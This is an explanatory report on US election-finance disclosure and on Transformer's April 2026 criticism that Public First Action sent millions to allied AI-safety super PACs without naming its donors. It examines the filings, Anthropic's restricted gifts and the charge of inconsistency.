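# Transformer's April 2026 criticism of Public First Action's undisclosed super PAC funding

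## How US election money is disclosed, and where the names stop

In April 2026 Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, argued in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action was hiding who pays for its election work. Public First Action is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and for openness by AI companies. It had given at least $5.5 million to three allied super PACs and would not name the donors behind that money. The article did not allege a crime.

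Readers need to know a good deal about American election law to follow the argument. A nonprofit like Public First Action can give money to a super PAC, which must publish its donors' names, but the nonprofit mostly does not have to publish the names of its own donors.

### Super PACs and what they report

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it stays independent of the candidates. It registers with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which receives campaign finance reports and enforces federal law on them. According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, a super PAC can take money from individuals, companies, unions and other political committees. It cannot contribute to a federal candidate, either directly or by coordinating its advertising with the campaign.

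Super PACs spend their money mostly on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Other filers* defines an independent expenditure as spending on a communication that expressly calls for the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate and is not coordinated with any candidate. For example, paying for a "Vote against Jones" billboard is an independent expenditure if Jones's opponent was not involved.

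Super PACs can raise unlimited sums because of two court rulings in 2010. In January the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that companies and unions could spend their own money on independent expenditures, reasoning that spending candidates do not control does not corrupt them. In March a federal appeals court extended that reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* to the gifts that pay for such spending, and ruled that the government may not cap gifts to a committee that makes only independent expenditures. That July the FEC told two groups that they could form such committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. An ordinary political action committee, which can give to candidates, may still take no more than $5,000 a year from any one person.

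The justices in *Citizens United* held, by eight votes to one, that the government can require political spenders to disclose their donors so that voters can decide how much weight to give a message (Petry 2026, in *Money in Politics Roundup*). A super PAC therefore files regular reports of everything it takes in and pays out, including transfers from other committees and its independent expenditures. Title 52 of the US Code requires committees to itemise contributors and payees above $200, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

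In 2026 a super PAC could choose to file quarterly or monthly. The FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* sets out these dates for a committee on the quarterly schedule:

| Report | Covers money up to | Due |
|---|---|---|
| April quarterly | 31 March | 15 April |
| July quarterly | 30 June | 15 July |
| October quarterly | 30 September | 15 October |
| Pre-general | 14 October | 22 October |
| Post-general | 23 November | 3 December |
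| Year-end | 31 December | 31 January 2027 |

Quarterly filers must file the pre-general report only if they have new contributions or spending to report in connection with the election. They may also have to file a similar report before a primary. Monthly filers file the pre-general and post-general reports instead of their usual November and December reports, according to the FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)*.

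Independent expenditures have a faster reporting timetable. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee must report within 48 hours once its spending on a given race reaches $10,000. In the last 20 days before the election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. These reports cover the spending, not the donors. The public can therefore learn within a day that a super PAC spent half a million dollars against a candidate, while the name of someone who gave to that super PAC on 15 October 2026 is not due until 3 December, a month after the vote.

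### The nonprofits and the limit on their election work

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of "social welfare" nonprofit under the US tax code. These groups may do some election work and generally don't have to name their donors publicly.

The tax code requires a 501(c)(4) group to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, but Treasury regulations soften this to "primarily", which allows some election work. According to the IRS (the federal tax agency), helping or opposing a candidate does not count as social welfare, but a 501(c)(4) may do some of it "so long as that is not its primary activity", though it may owe tax on that spending. A 1981 IRS ruling takes much the same position and gives an organisation whose main activity was rating candidates as an example of a group that does not qualify. The restriction is meant to keep groups that exist mainly to sway elections under section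 527 of the tax code, where they must disclose their donors.

A 501(c)(4) can lobby for laws without limit, even as its main activity, if the laws bear on its purpose. That leaves a lot of room for issue advertising, which is about a policy and sometimes names a politician but does not tell people how to vote. Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, gives the usual example of an advertisement asking viewers to call Congressman Smith and tell him to stop raising their taxes.

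Groups generally do not have to report an advertisement to the FEC if it mentions a candidate but does not call for a vote. Massoglia (2025) explains in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion* that the exception is for television and radio advertisements about candidates within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Online advertisements that do not call for a vote are exempt even if they run just before an election. The IRS weighs the facts and circumstances to decide what counts as campaigning, rather than using these windows, so an advertisement that never says "vote for" might still count toward the limit on a nonprofit's election work.

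Neither the statute nor the regulations give a percentage for that allowance. The usual reading is that election work must stay under half of a group's spending, and Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* similarly describes the limit as election spending that does not make up the majority of a group's work. Lawyers tend to be more careful. BakerHostetler, a law firm that advises such groups, says in *Courts Revisit The Rules For Section 501(c)(4) Political Activity And Exempt Status* (2025) that IRS guidance and past practice point to a ceiling of 40 per cent of a year's spending.

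In September 2025 a federal judge, Jia Cobb, ruled for Freedom Path, a nonprofit that the IRS had refused a tax exemption, and found the agency's standard unconstitutionally vague as applied to that group. According to Thomson Reuters' *Cloudy Future for 501(c)(4) Orgs*, Cobb noted that the IRS had at times drawn the line at 49 per cent of a group's activity and at other times at anything "more than insubstantial".

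Those two tests differ widely, and the court asked both sides to propose a better one. Freedom Path offered a ceiling of 49 per cent as one option. The IRS proposed that campaigning should form "no substantial part" of a group's activities. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), which favours stricter disclosure, argued in a brief that neither test has any basis in the statute. At a hearing in May 2026, the government asked the court not to set any bright line, according to Law360's *FREEDOM PATH, INC v. INTERNAL REVENUE SERVICE et al*.

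The answer determines how much a nonprofit must spend on other things. If it gives $1 million to super PACs, does no other election work, and counts the whole gift against its limit, a 49 per cent limit requires about $1.04 million of other spending in the same year. A 40 per cent limit requires $1.5 million. Under "no substantial part", the nonprofit would presumably need several times that, though nobody can say how many.

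The public can check any of this mainly through the group's annual tax return, Form 990, which comes late. A 501(c)(4) does not have to say how much it has raised or spent until it files, and a return for 2026 is not due until May 2027, or November with an extension. Schedule C of the return, which is public, describes the group's political activity. Schedule B covers large donors, but Chung (2025) notes in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* that details identifying them are generally not public.

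Since 2020, the IRS has not routinely received the names either. Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) reports that a rule published in May of that year lets a 501(c)(4) list only the amount each substantial contributor gave. The group must still keep the names and addresses in its own records and produce them if the IRS examines it.

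### One gift, two routes

Suppose an investor called Ellis wants to spend $1 million on the 2026 elections through a super PAC that files quarterly.

Ellis might write the super PAC a $1 million cheque on 1 September. The super PAC's October report, due on the 15th, then lists Ellis as the source. If the super PAC spends the money on 12 October on television advertisements against a candidate for the House of Representatives, it has to report that spending within 48 hours. By the middle of October, nearly three weeks before the election, a reporter or a rival campaign can compare the two filings and tell voters in the district that Ellis is helping to pay for the advertisements.

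Now suppose that Ellis gives the same $1 million on the same day to a 501(c)(4). The nonprofit deposits it with its other donors' money, and on 20 September gives $1 million to the super PAC. The October report again shows a $1 million contribution, but lists the nonprofit as the contributor. The entry is accurate, because the nonprofit did give the money. The same advertisements run on 12 October and the same 48-hour report follows. Some time in 2027 the nonprofit files its tax return, which lists its election spending and, separately, a $1 million gift from an unnamed donor. The nonprofit has Ellis's name in its own files, but voters may never learn it unless Ellis or the nonprofit reveals it or it leaks.

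In this second case Ellis is the original source: the person or company whose money it first was, before any organisation passed it on. Super PACs have to report their donors, but as the Congressional Research Service puts it, the original source "is not necessarily disclosed". (With a real nonprofit it can also be hard to say whose money went where, since many people's gifts share one account.)

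Dark money is election spending whose original source is not publicly disclosed. The term is a critic's label, not a legal category, and writers use it differently. The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?* calls it "a loosely defined term". Massoglia applies it to election money from nonprofits and shell companies that need not name their donors and choose not to. Transformer also applies it to the organisation itself, calling Public First Action a "dark money" vehicle. That usage can obscure the fact that the organisation chooses not to name its donors. The tax code allows a 501(c)(4) to publish a list of its donors, and doing so would not change its legal form.

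Giving through the nonprofit is usually legal. Ellis may give any amount to a 501(c)(4), the 501(c)(4) may do some election work, and a super PAC may accept any amount from it. Massoglia, writing for the Brennan Center, which wants Congress to require more disclosure, says that the lack of transparency does not make the spending illegal. Particular transfers can still be illegal, for instance if a donor gives to the super PAC under the nonprofit's name.

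The route is also common. In a count of FEC data published on the day of the November 2026 midterms, Legum found $1.4 billion in that election cycle from nonprofits that do not disclose their donors, more than six times the amount at the same stage in 2018. The count combines gifts to super PACs with the nonprofits' own reported spending. It stops in mid-October and misses most issue advertising, so the real total is higher. The latest breakdown between gifts and direct spending is for 2024, when Massoglia put dark money in federal races at $1.9 billion. About $1.3 billion of that went to super PACs, and only $43 million was direct spending that the nonprofits reported to the FEC, down from about $309 million in 2012. Some $1.2 billion of the 2024 total backed Democrats and $664 million backed Republicans. A single nonprofit supporting Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris accounted for more than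 $304 million. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* put Public First Action's gifts to its allied super PACs at over $11 million by the middle of 2026, which is less than one per cent of Legum's total.

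## The Public First network and the money that passed through it

### One nonprofit and three super PACs

Former US representatives Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action in 2025. According to a news roundup by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, the group launched with two affiliated super PACs to counter a $100 million campaign by the technology industry against AI regulation. Their rival was Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours lighter rules and gets most of its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife.

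According to Citation Needed, a site that tracks technology money in elections, Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which backs Republicans and registered with the FEC on 25 November 2025. Carson leads the other super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats.

By February 2026 there was a third committee, the bipartisan Public First PAC. It registered as "Public First", so it is easy to confuse with the nonprofit. It started the year with no cash. Transformer's *Public First* (2026), a page in its tracker of AI election money, showed that the PAC had bought no candidate advertising of its own by 2 December. The PAC passes most of what it raises to the other two committees.

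Carson heads both Public First Action and Jobs and Democracy PAC, so the same person is in charge of both donor and recipient when the nonprofit gives to the PAC. Stewart, who co-founded Public First Action and leads Defending Our Values PAC, is in much the same position. Public First Action therefore works more like the network's treasury than an ordinary outside contributor to these committees.

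The nonprofit also advertises in its own name. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes a campaign to support Republican lawmakers who had backed AI guardrails, starting with more than $7 million of advertising about Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. The FEC's *Public First Action Inc* lists the nonprofit as a filer of "electioneering communications", the legal term for broadcast advertisements that mention a candidate shortly before an election without asking for a vote. This spending does not pass through the super PACs and is not included in the totals below.

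### Anthropic's money and its restriction

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave Public First Action $20 million. Most people who followed the subject assumed the money was for elections. Bloomberg, the Washington Post and Transformer all wrote as though Anthropic were funding the super PACs through the nonprofit, and Transformer later acknowledged that it had done so. Anthropic's announcement was vague about whether the money was for elections.

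The correction came in April, in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that "Anthropic restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections" and that the gift was for educating the public on AI policy. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed this until Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

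The network probably benefited from its silence about its funding. Transformer argued that Anthropic's apparent backing made Public First Action look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future, helped it attract other donors, and reassured politicians that they could support regulation without losing their seats. Transformer also suggested that the group might be a "paper tiger" without that backing. That now looks wrong, because in the six months after the article appeared, the nonprofit sent its super PACs more than three times what it had sent them before.

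In July Anthropic gave another $20 million, for a total of $40 million, and this time it published the restriction. It said both gifts were exclusively for the nonprofit's public education and policy work, and that the group could not use either one to "influence the election" of candidates at any level of government, from town councils to Congress. This is broader than the April statement, which covered only federal elections. Neither statement includes the agreement with Public First Action or explains how anyone checks that the nonprofit follows it.

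Whether an advertisement counts as "influence" depends on how the word is defined. Public First Action ran one saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer pointed out that the IRS would not necessarily count this as campaigning, because the advertisement does not tell anyone how to vote. Yet flattering a sitting congressman in an election year could plainly help him. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic's money paid for the advertisement, or whether Anthropic would regard it as a breach.

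The older impression has lasted. Citation Needed's *Public First* still describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, published in late September 2026, counts Anthropic among the companies and people who gave over $180 million in "an open effort to elect candidates". If the restriction held, both are wrong about whose money reached the super PACs.

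### How the first $5.5 million adds up

Until mid-April 2026, FEC records showed only one gift from the nonprofit to its super PACs, $50,000 to Defending Our Values PAC. The quarterly reports filed then, which covered transactions through 31 March, showed the rest. Citation Needed lists seven transfers, one on 24 December 2025 and six between 17 and 24 February 2026.

| Recipient | Transfers from Public First Action | Total |
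|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $500,000, $650,000 and $1.5 million | $2.65 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $50,000, $350,000 and $1.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Public First PAC | $1 million | $1 million |
| All three | | $5.55 million |

The list gives amounts for the network as a whole, but only this division fits the committees' own totals. Transformer's tracker page on the Democratic committee, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), lists $2.65 million from Public First Action, the same amount as in the first row.

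For the Republican committee, Defending Our Values PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) gives $4,866,483.90 for the year up to 3 June in the category that holds the nonprofit's gifts. Take away a $3 million transfer of 16 April, which falls outside the first quarter, and $1,866,483.90 remains. The two February transfers explain $1.85 million of it. The last $16,000 or so is too small to affect the argument. (The $50,000 from December belongs to the previous year's accounts.)

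Anyone repeating this check could easily miss the money, because two of the super PACs report the nonprofit's gifts as "other federal receipts" rather than as contributions. The FEC's form lists dividends and interest as examples of such receipts. On 3 June, Defending Our Values PAC had $461,000 on its contribution lines and more than ten times as much under other receipts.

Adding transfers between sister committees to the $5.55 million would count the same money twice. In the first quarter, Public First PAC passed $740,000 to the Democratic committee and $300,000 to the Republican one, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Those transfers total $1.04 million, which matches Public First's later *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026): the committee had passed on $4.34 million by the end of June, $3.3 million of it since 1 April. Including the $1.04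 million would wrongly raise the total to $6.59 million, because the $5.55 million already includes the nonprofit's $1 million, counted when it reached Public First PAC.

Some of the $1.04 million did not come from Public First Action. The only other large gift Public First PAC received that quarter was $500,000 from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The PAC sent out the $300,000 on 11 February, almost two weeks before it received the nonprofit's $1 million, so that money must have come from Cohen. About $200,000 of his gift remained, so at least $540,000 of the $740,000 must have come from Public First Action.

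### From "not Anthropic's" to "unnamed donors"

Transformer concluded that at least $5.5 million had come from donors other than Anthropic who "declined to expose their identity". Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly disclosed donor, and its money could not go to federal elections. Because the super PACs exist to spend on federal elections, Transformer reasoned that the money they received must have come from other donors.

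This holds only if Public First Action kept to the restriction. Outsiders cannot confirm that it did, because the nonprofit's accounts are not public. There is no particular reason to doubt it, though, since a breach would have risked the goodwill of its largest known donor, which went on to give another $20 million in July. If the nonprofit did break the restriction, some of the $5.5 million would have come from that donor, whose name is already public, and that would be a different and probably worse scandal.

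Even if a nonprofit fully complies with the restriction on a gift, the gift can affect elections by freeing other money. For example, a nonprofit with $20 million from other donors and no gift from Anthropic could spend at most $9.8 million on elections if it held that work to 49 per cent of its spending, the most generous of the usual readings of the tax rules. The other $10.2 million would have to go to education or lobbying. If Anthropic then gave it $20 million that could only be spent on education, the nonprofit would have $40 million to spend and its limit for elections would double to $19.6 million. The other donors' money could cover all of that, so none of the restricted gift would need to go to a super PAC.

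Public records don't show whether something like this happened at Public First Action. The timing fits, since nearly all of the first $5.55 million moved in the same month as Anthropic's gift. But the timing also has an ordinary explanation, because the super PACs needed cash that quarter to spend on House primaries in Texas and North Carolina. Anthropic's statements support the claim that it did not pay for the election work, but not the broader claim that its gift made no difference to that work.

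The inference also reveals little about the donors. The $5.5 million could have come from one person or several hundred. Some donors may already be named in FEC records, because a person can give openly to Public First PAC and also give to the nonprofit. The phrase "declined to expose" suggests a decision that the evidence does not show, since donors to a 501(c)(4) don't have to do anything to stay anonymous. Some may have chosen the nonprofit to hide their identities, while others may have given to an AI policy group without knowing how much of their money would go to super PACs.

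### The transfers after March

The nonprofit gave much more once the spring primaries were under way. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, a report on the July filings, Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy PAC alone nearly $10 million between April and June. With the $3 million that went to Defending Our Values PAC in April, the total passed $18 million by the end of June. Transformer's figure of "over $11m", from about 1 July, predated those filings. The nonprofit gave about $6 million more over the summer.

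Transformer's tracker compiles the totals to 30 September from FEC data. Two of its pages list the nonprofit twice, once as "Public First Action" and once with "Inc" added, so the two amounts must be added together. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), for instance, lists $4.87 million and $3.07 million.

| Super PAC, to 30 September 2026 | Total raised | From Public First Action | From Public First PAC |
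|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $0.30 million |
| Public First PAC | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | none |
| All three | $34.06 million | $24.34 million | $4.35 million |

The last column shows transfers within the network. Excluding these, the three super PACs took in $29.71 million, 82 per cent of it from Public First Action. Jobs and Democracy PAC's income also includes about $980,000 from Bryson Gillette, the firm that produces and places its advertisements, which is probably a refund rather than a gift. If so, Public First Action's share of the remaining money is 85 per cent.

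In the Bellingcat investigation *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) took the same three amounts from the filings: $1 million, $15.4 million and $7.9 million. Citation Needed reports much lower income, with $12.9 million raised and $23.3 million spent. Its count of receipts must be incomplete, because the committees could hardly have spent that much more than they took in.

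If the nonprofit followed Anthropic's restriction, at least $24.3 million had come from donors the public cannot identify by the end of September, up from at least $5.5 million in April. The total excludes money to super PACs outside the network, such as $2 million to Latino Victory Fund in June.

It also stops five weeks before the vote. The committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December, and on 1 and 2 December the tracker's fundraising totals still ended at 30 September, although its figures for independent expenditures were newer. Defending Our Values PAC had spent $7.88 million on independent expenditures by 1 December, more than its total spending through September, so it kept buying advertisements after that month. It may well have paid for them with the $632,871 it held on 30 September, without any new gift from the nonprofit.

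### The candidates who benefited

By 1 December the two party committees had spent $26.4 million on independent expenditures, 57 per cent of it supporting Alex Bores, a Democrat who favours AI regulation. Bores lost the primary for New York's 12th congressional district to Micah Lasher.

| Candidate | Party and seat | Spending in support |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democrat, New York 12th | $15.03 million |
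| Valerie Foushee | Democrat, North Carolina 4th | $1.62 million |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican, Texas 35th | $1.49 million |
| Celeste Maloy | Republican, Utah 3rd | $1.00 million |
| Rhett Marques | Republican, Alabama 2nd | $0.96 million |
| Alexandra Mealer | Republican, Texas 9th | $0.90 million |
| Scott Singer | Republican, Florida 25th | $0.86 million |
| Kevin Hern | Republican, Oklahoma (Senate) | $0.81 million |

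The network seldom attacked anyone. Its largest negative campaign, at $740,265, was against Daniel Franzese, a Republican in the same Florida district as Singer.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in spending on all the primaries by the Public First network and Leading the Future, including $21.3 million for and against Bores. Most of the money supporting Bores must have come from the nonprofit Public First Action, because Jobs and Democracy PAC had only about $5.3 million from all other sources up to the end of September. Even if the PAC had spent all of that on the New York race, Public First Action's unnamed donors would still have covered $9.7 million of the $15 million supporting Bores.

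### The donors with names

In April Transformer counted six individuals who had given directly to the super PACs, which looks right, though the count was soon out of date. Five of them appear in the first-quarter records. Cohen gave $500,000 to Public First PAC. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to Defending Our Values PAC. Peter Lofgren, an Anthropic researcher, and Donovan Liam, a self-employed trader, gave that committee $5,000 each, and Matthew Fisher of Adobe gave it $1,000. The sixth was presumably one of the donors to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

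By 30 September the tracker's pages on the three committees named 16 people, who had given about $4.3 million in total. Most of the money arrived in May and June, and most went to Public First PAC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million on 4 May. News outlets reported his donation only after the July filing, for example in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In June Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec of Anthropic $500,000, Leike another $400,000, and Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind $250,000 each. Smaller donors included Todor Markov of Meta, who gave $100,000 across two committees, and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI, who gave $5,000.

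Amodei and five Anthropic employees gave nearly $3.4 million of the $4.3 million. Anthropic barred its corporate money from the elections, but its chief executive and some of its staff personally provided a substantial part of the network's disclosed election funding. Nothing in the filings suggests that the company directed or reimbursed these gifts. The gifts are also why Anthropic often appears in lists of the network's funders. Citation Needed, for example, groups donors by employer and lists $3,154,900 from six people under "Anthropic PBC".

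Between 8 and 11 June, five people gave Public First PAC $2.4 million. On 12 June, Public First PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was then supporting Bores. Because these gifts were disclosed, the public can connect the donors with that race, but it can't identify the donors behind the nonprofit's much larger share.

### The claimed $80 million

Public First Action has published several fundraising totals, each without a breakdown. In February Carson told the New York Times that the group had raised nearly $50 million. When Transformer asked in April whether this figure referred to the nonprofit or the super PACs, a spokesperson did not answer. Later that month Carson told Axios that the nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash. On 30 June the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios'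 *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million. If both statements are true, about $60 million had come from other donors.

Outsiders can confirm a little over half of the $80 million claimed in June. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift. By June, Public First Action had sent more than $18 million to its super PACs and $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, and that money came from donors other than Anthropic if the restriction held. Named individuals had given the super PACs about $4.3 million, which may or may not be part of the group's total. These amounts add up to roughly $45 million. The same calculation for the end of September, including Anthropic's second gift and the summer's transfers, gives about $71 million. Adding the second gift to the $80 million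 would imply a total of at least $100 million.

The gap is not evidence that the claim is false, because the nonprofit could have held the rest in cash or spent it on its own advertising, such as the $15 million Republican campaign. Its 2026 tax return is not yet available. But a large total was useful to Public First Action. Carson presented the June figure as a message to politicians that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", and that message is more persuasive if the group appears to have more money.

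## Transformer's case that the donors should be named

Transformer published its criticism in the second half of April 2026, the week after the super PACs filed the quarterly reports that revealed most of the early transfers. The opinion article drew on the publication's own reporting. Others had already noticed how Public First Action was set up. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, for example, called it a "dark-money nonprofit" in February. Transformer added a dollar figure and an argument for why the donors' anonymity was wrong.

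### The argument, premise by premise

Transformer argues that campaign finance law exists partly to let voters know who is trying to sway their votes. Super PACs must name their donors for that reason, and passing the money through a nonprofit defeats that purpose. Transformer also argues that Public First Action should be as transparent as it asks AI companies to be.

The first premise is hard to dispute as a description of the law, since the Supreme Court gave much the same reason in *Citizens United*. But the court only allowed the government to require disclosure; it did not hold that voters have a right to every name. Transformer is therefore making the moral claim that people who spend money to change how others vote owe those voters a chance to consider where the message came from. Someone who thinks voters should judge an advertisement purely on its content would reject that claim,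 whatever they thought of Public First Action.

Transformer limits its demand to donors whose money went on to super PACs. It accepts that the usual work of a 501(c)(4), such as polling and educational events, "arguably does not have a vital need for funding transparency". By this reasoning, a donor who paid only for the group's lobbying could stay anonymous. Oddly, the nonprofit's only publicly known donor in April, Anthropic, could also have stayed anonymous, because it had barred the group from using its gift in federal elections.

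The article does not specify what Public First Action should publish. The group could list the donors whose money reached the super PACs, though pooled gifts would make the list imprecise. If it is honouring Anthropic's restriction, it must already track which money it can use in elections, so it could at least name the large donors who set no such limit. It could also avoid the problem in future by asking people who want to fund election work to give directly to the super PACs, as Michael Cohen and Jan Leike did.

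The third premise, about the effect of giving through the nonprofit, is mostly documented. Transformer goes beyond the record when it describes the donors as "avoiding the legislative structures" that would hold them accountable, because outsiders don't know why the donors chose the nonprofit. But the argument holds without this claim, because voters lack the names whatever the donors intended.

These three premises apply to many groups besides Public First Action. Transformer acknowledges that nonprofits often fund super PACs in Washington, and it expected Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that supports the Trump administration's approach to AI, to create one of its own. A common practice can still be bad, but if the complaint is only that voters can't see the original source of the money, it also applies to most of the $1.4 billion that Legum counted across American politics. Transformer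 covers the politics of AI, so it has reason to write about this group and not the others. But its case that Public First Action has a special duty to name its donors depends on the last premise.

### What Public First Action asks of AI companies

Public First Action's website lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. The group's questions to candidates give some idea of what this covers. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), the questionnaire it sent them in February 2026 asked about whistleblower protections, national security risks, and how to divide AI policy between Congress and the states.

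The network's choice of candidates is more revealing. More than half of its spending on independent expenditures supported Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* says several other states have followed the model of that act and California's SB 53 to make AI development more transparent. SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each powerful new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would threaten security.

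Transparency is only part of the group's agenda. Its first advertisement supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act and a bill for a national AI framework, and Defending Our Values PAC backed Senator Pete Ricketts for wanting to keep advanced chips away from foreign adversaries. Still, a law like SB 53 reasonably represents what the group wants from AI companies. The table compares it with the rules for super PACs.

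| | Safety disclosure under SB 53 | Donor disclosure by super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Committees that spend money on elections |
| What they disclose | Safety plans, reports on new models, serious incidents | Names of donors above $200, and the amounts |
| To whom | The public, and a state agency for incidents | The FEC, which publishes the reports |
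| Harm it should prevent | Accidents and misuse, possibly on a catastrophic scale | Corruption, and voters not knowing who is behind a message |

### Is the group being inconsistent?

Public First Action isn't strictly contradicting itself, because the two columns have little in common. SB 53 doesn't make AI companies name their investors, which would be the closest match to a nonprofit naming its donors. The closest match to a safety plan or an incident report would be an account of what the group does, and the super PACs already report which candidates they support and how much they spend. The group can also care more about one kind of secrecy than another without being inconsistent.

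Transformer concedes that the potential downside of opaque AI development is "very different" from that of undisclosed campaign contributions, and that Public First Action's concern is AI risk and "not cleaning up American politics". But it argues that in both cases "required transparency gives the public a method for auditing operations", and material for criticism if the public doesn't like what it finds.

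This is too broad as a general principle. The public could audit journalism more easily if reporters had to name confidential sources, but Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* promises to protect sources who have good reason to stay anonymous. Transformer's exception for issue advocacy also shows that it doesn't want everyone to disclose everything. Perhaps the public should be able to check on only those organisations that have a lot of power over them and might want to hide things they would object to. A company developing a dangerous AI model fits that description. A group that spends tens of millions of dollars on elections does too, though less dramatically.

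The difference in stakes also looks smaller from Public First Action's own point of view. The group pays for election advertising because it thinks elected officials will decide how safely companies develop AI. If that's right, whoever pays to influence those elections is helping to influence the same risks that make transparency from AI companies so important. (Someone could also draw the opposite lesson: if the stakes are that high, winning might matter more than telling voters who paid.)

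The reasons for wanting AI companies to disclose their work may also apply to political donors. Suppose a transparency law covered only large AI companies, and one of them moved its riskiest research to a small affiliate that didn't have to report. The company might break no law, but supporters of AI transparency would say it had defeated the law's purpose. Transformer makes much the same complaint about Public First Action. The comparison isn't perfect, since Congress has known for years that nonprofits fund super PACs and has left that route open. Yet the group would have trouble objecting to what the company did while defending its own funding arrangement, unless it thinks, roughly as defenders of donor privacy do, that donors have a claim to privacy that AI companies lack.

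Public First Action could also reply that it wants a law that applies to every AI company. People can support a rule for everybody without following a similar rule on their own, just as someone who favours higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for paying only what they owe. The charge of hypocrisy would be much stronger if the group had opposed a law requiring nonprofits to name their donors, but Transformer doesn't allege that.

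The "different harms" defence is a little harder for Public First Action's two founders personally, because both work with organisations that treat hidden or deceptive influence on the public as a reason to regulate AI. Chris Stewart became chair of the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, in October 2025, according to the institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). Its policy brief *AI Transparency* argues for mandatory disclosure by AI companies so that Americans do not live in "an information environment they cannot see or scrutinize". The think tank worries that AI products could shape public opinion without the public's consent, which is close to the usual worry about secret election money. Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another AI policy nonprofit, whose *our priorities* includes a ban on using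 deceptive AI-generated audio and images to influence federal elections. Neither document is Public First Action's own, and the group may want transparency for other reasons.

Transformer's more direct example of inconsistency is what Public First Action says about its rival. The group has repeatedly accused Leading the Future of claiming to want a federal standard while privately fighting any regulation. A spokesperson also told Transformer that "anti-regulatory voices" were trying to buy the election. These are complaints about candour and money in politics, so Public First Action can't answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that AI safety and campaign finance are different issues. Hiding your aims is still different from hiding your donors, and Public First Action is fairly open about its aims. But a group that accuses others of trying to buy an election invites the question of who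 is paying for its own side. Transformer concludes that the group's criticism "loses a lot of its punch", which seems fair.

Transformer also calls the group's position "ironic", which is about as strong a criticism as the comparison with AI policy can support. The group's conduct is in real tension with its demands, but the group has some reasonable ways to explain the difference.

Even clear hypocrisy would not show that Public First Action was wrong about AI policy, because the merits of a law like SB 53 don't depend on whether its supporters are hypocrites. Nor would hypocrisy by itself show that the group should name its donors. The group could also become consistent by no longer asking AI companies for transparency, which Transformer obviously doesn't want. Transformer's conclusion therefore depends on its earlier premises about what voters are owed. The inconsistency mainly damages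 the group's credibility, which matters a good deal to an organisation trying to persuade politicians and the public.

### The donors' reputation for openness

According to Transformer, the people who gave openly to the super PACs came largely from the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, and from the overlapping community of people worried about AI risk. Transformer says these communities value transparency, "radical candor" and vigorous debate, and suggests that one would expect such donors to want Public First Action to be more open about its other funders.

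Some evidence supports this description. Transformer's article on "hard money", meaning direct contributions to candidates, found many posts about political giving on LessWrong, an online forum popular in these communities. People discussed the tax consequences of donating stock and publicly urged each other to support particular candidates. Anthropic employees gave heavily to some of the same candidates, including $186,000 to Bores. Campaigns have to disclose the names of donors who give more than $200, so these donors knew their names could become public.

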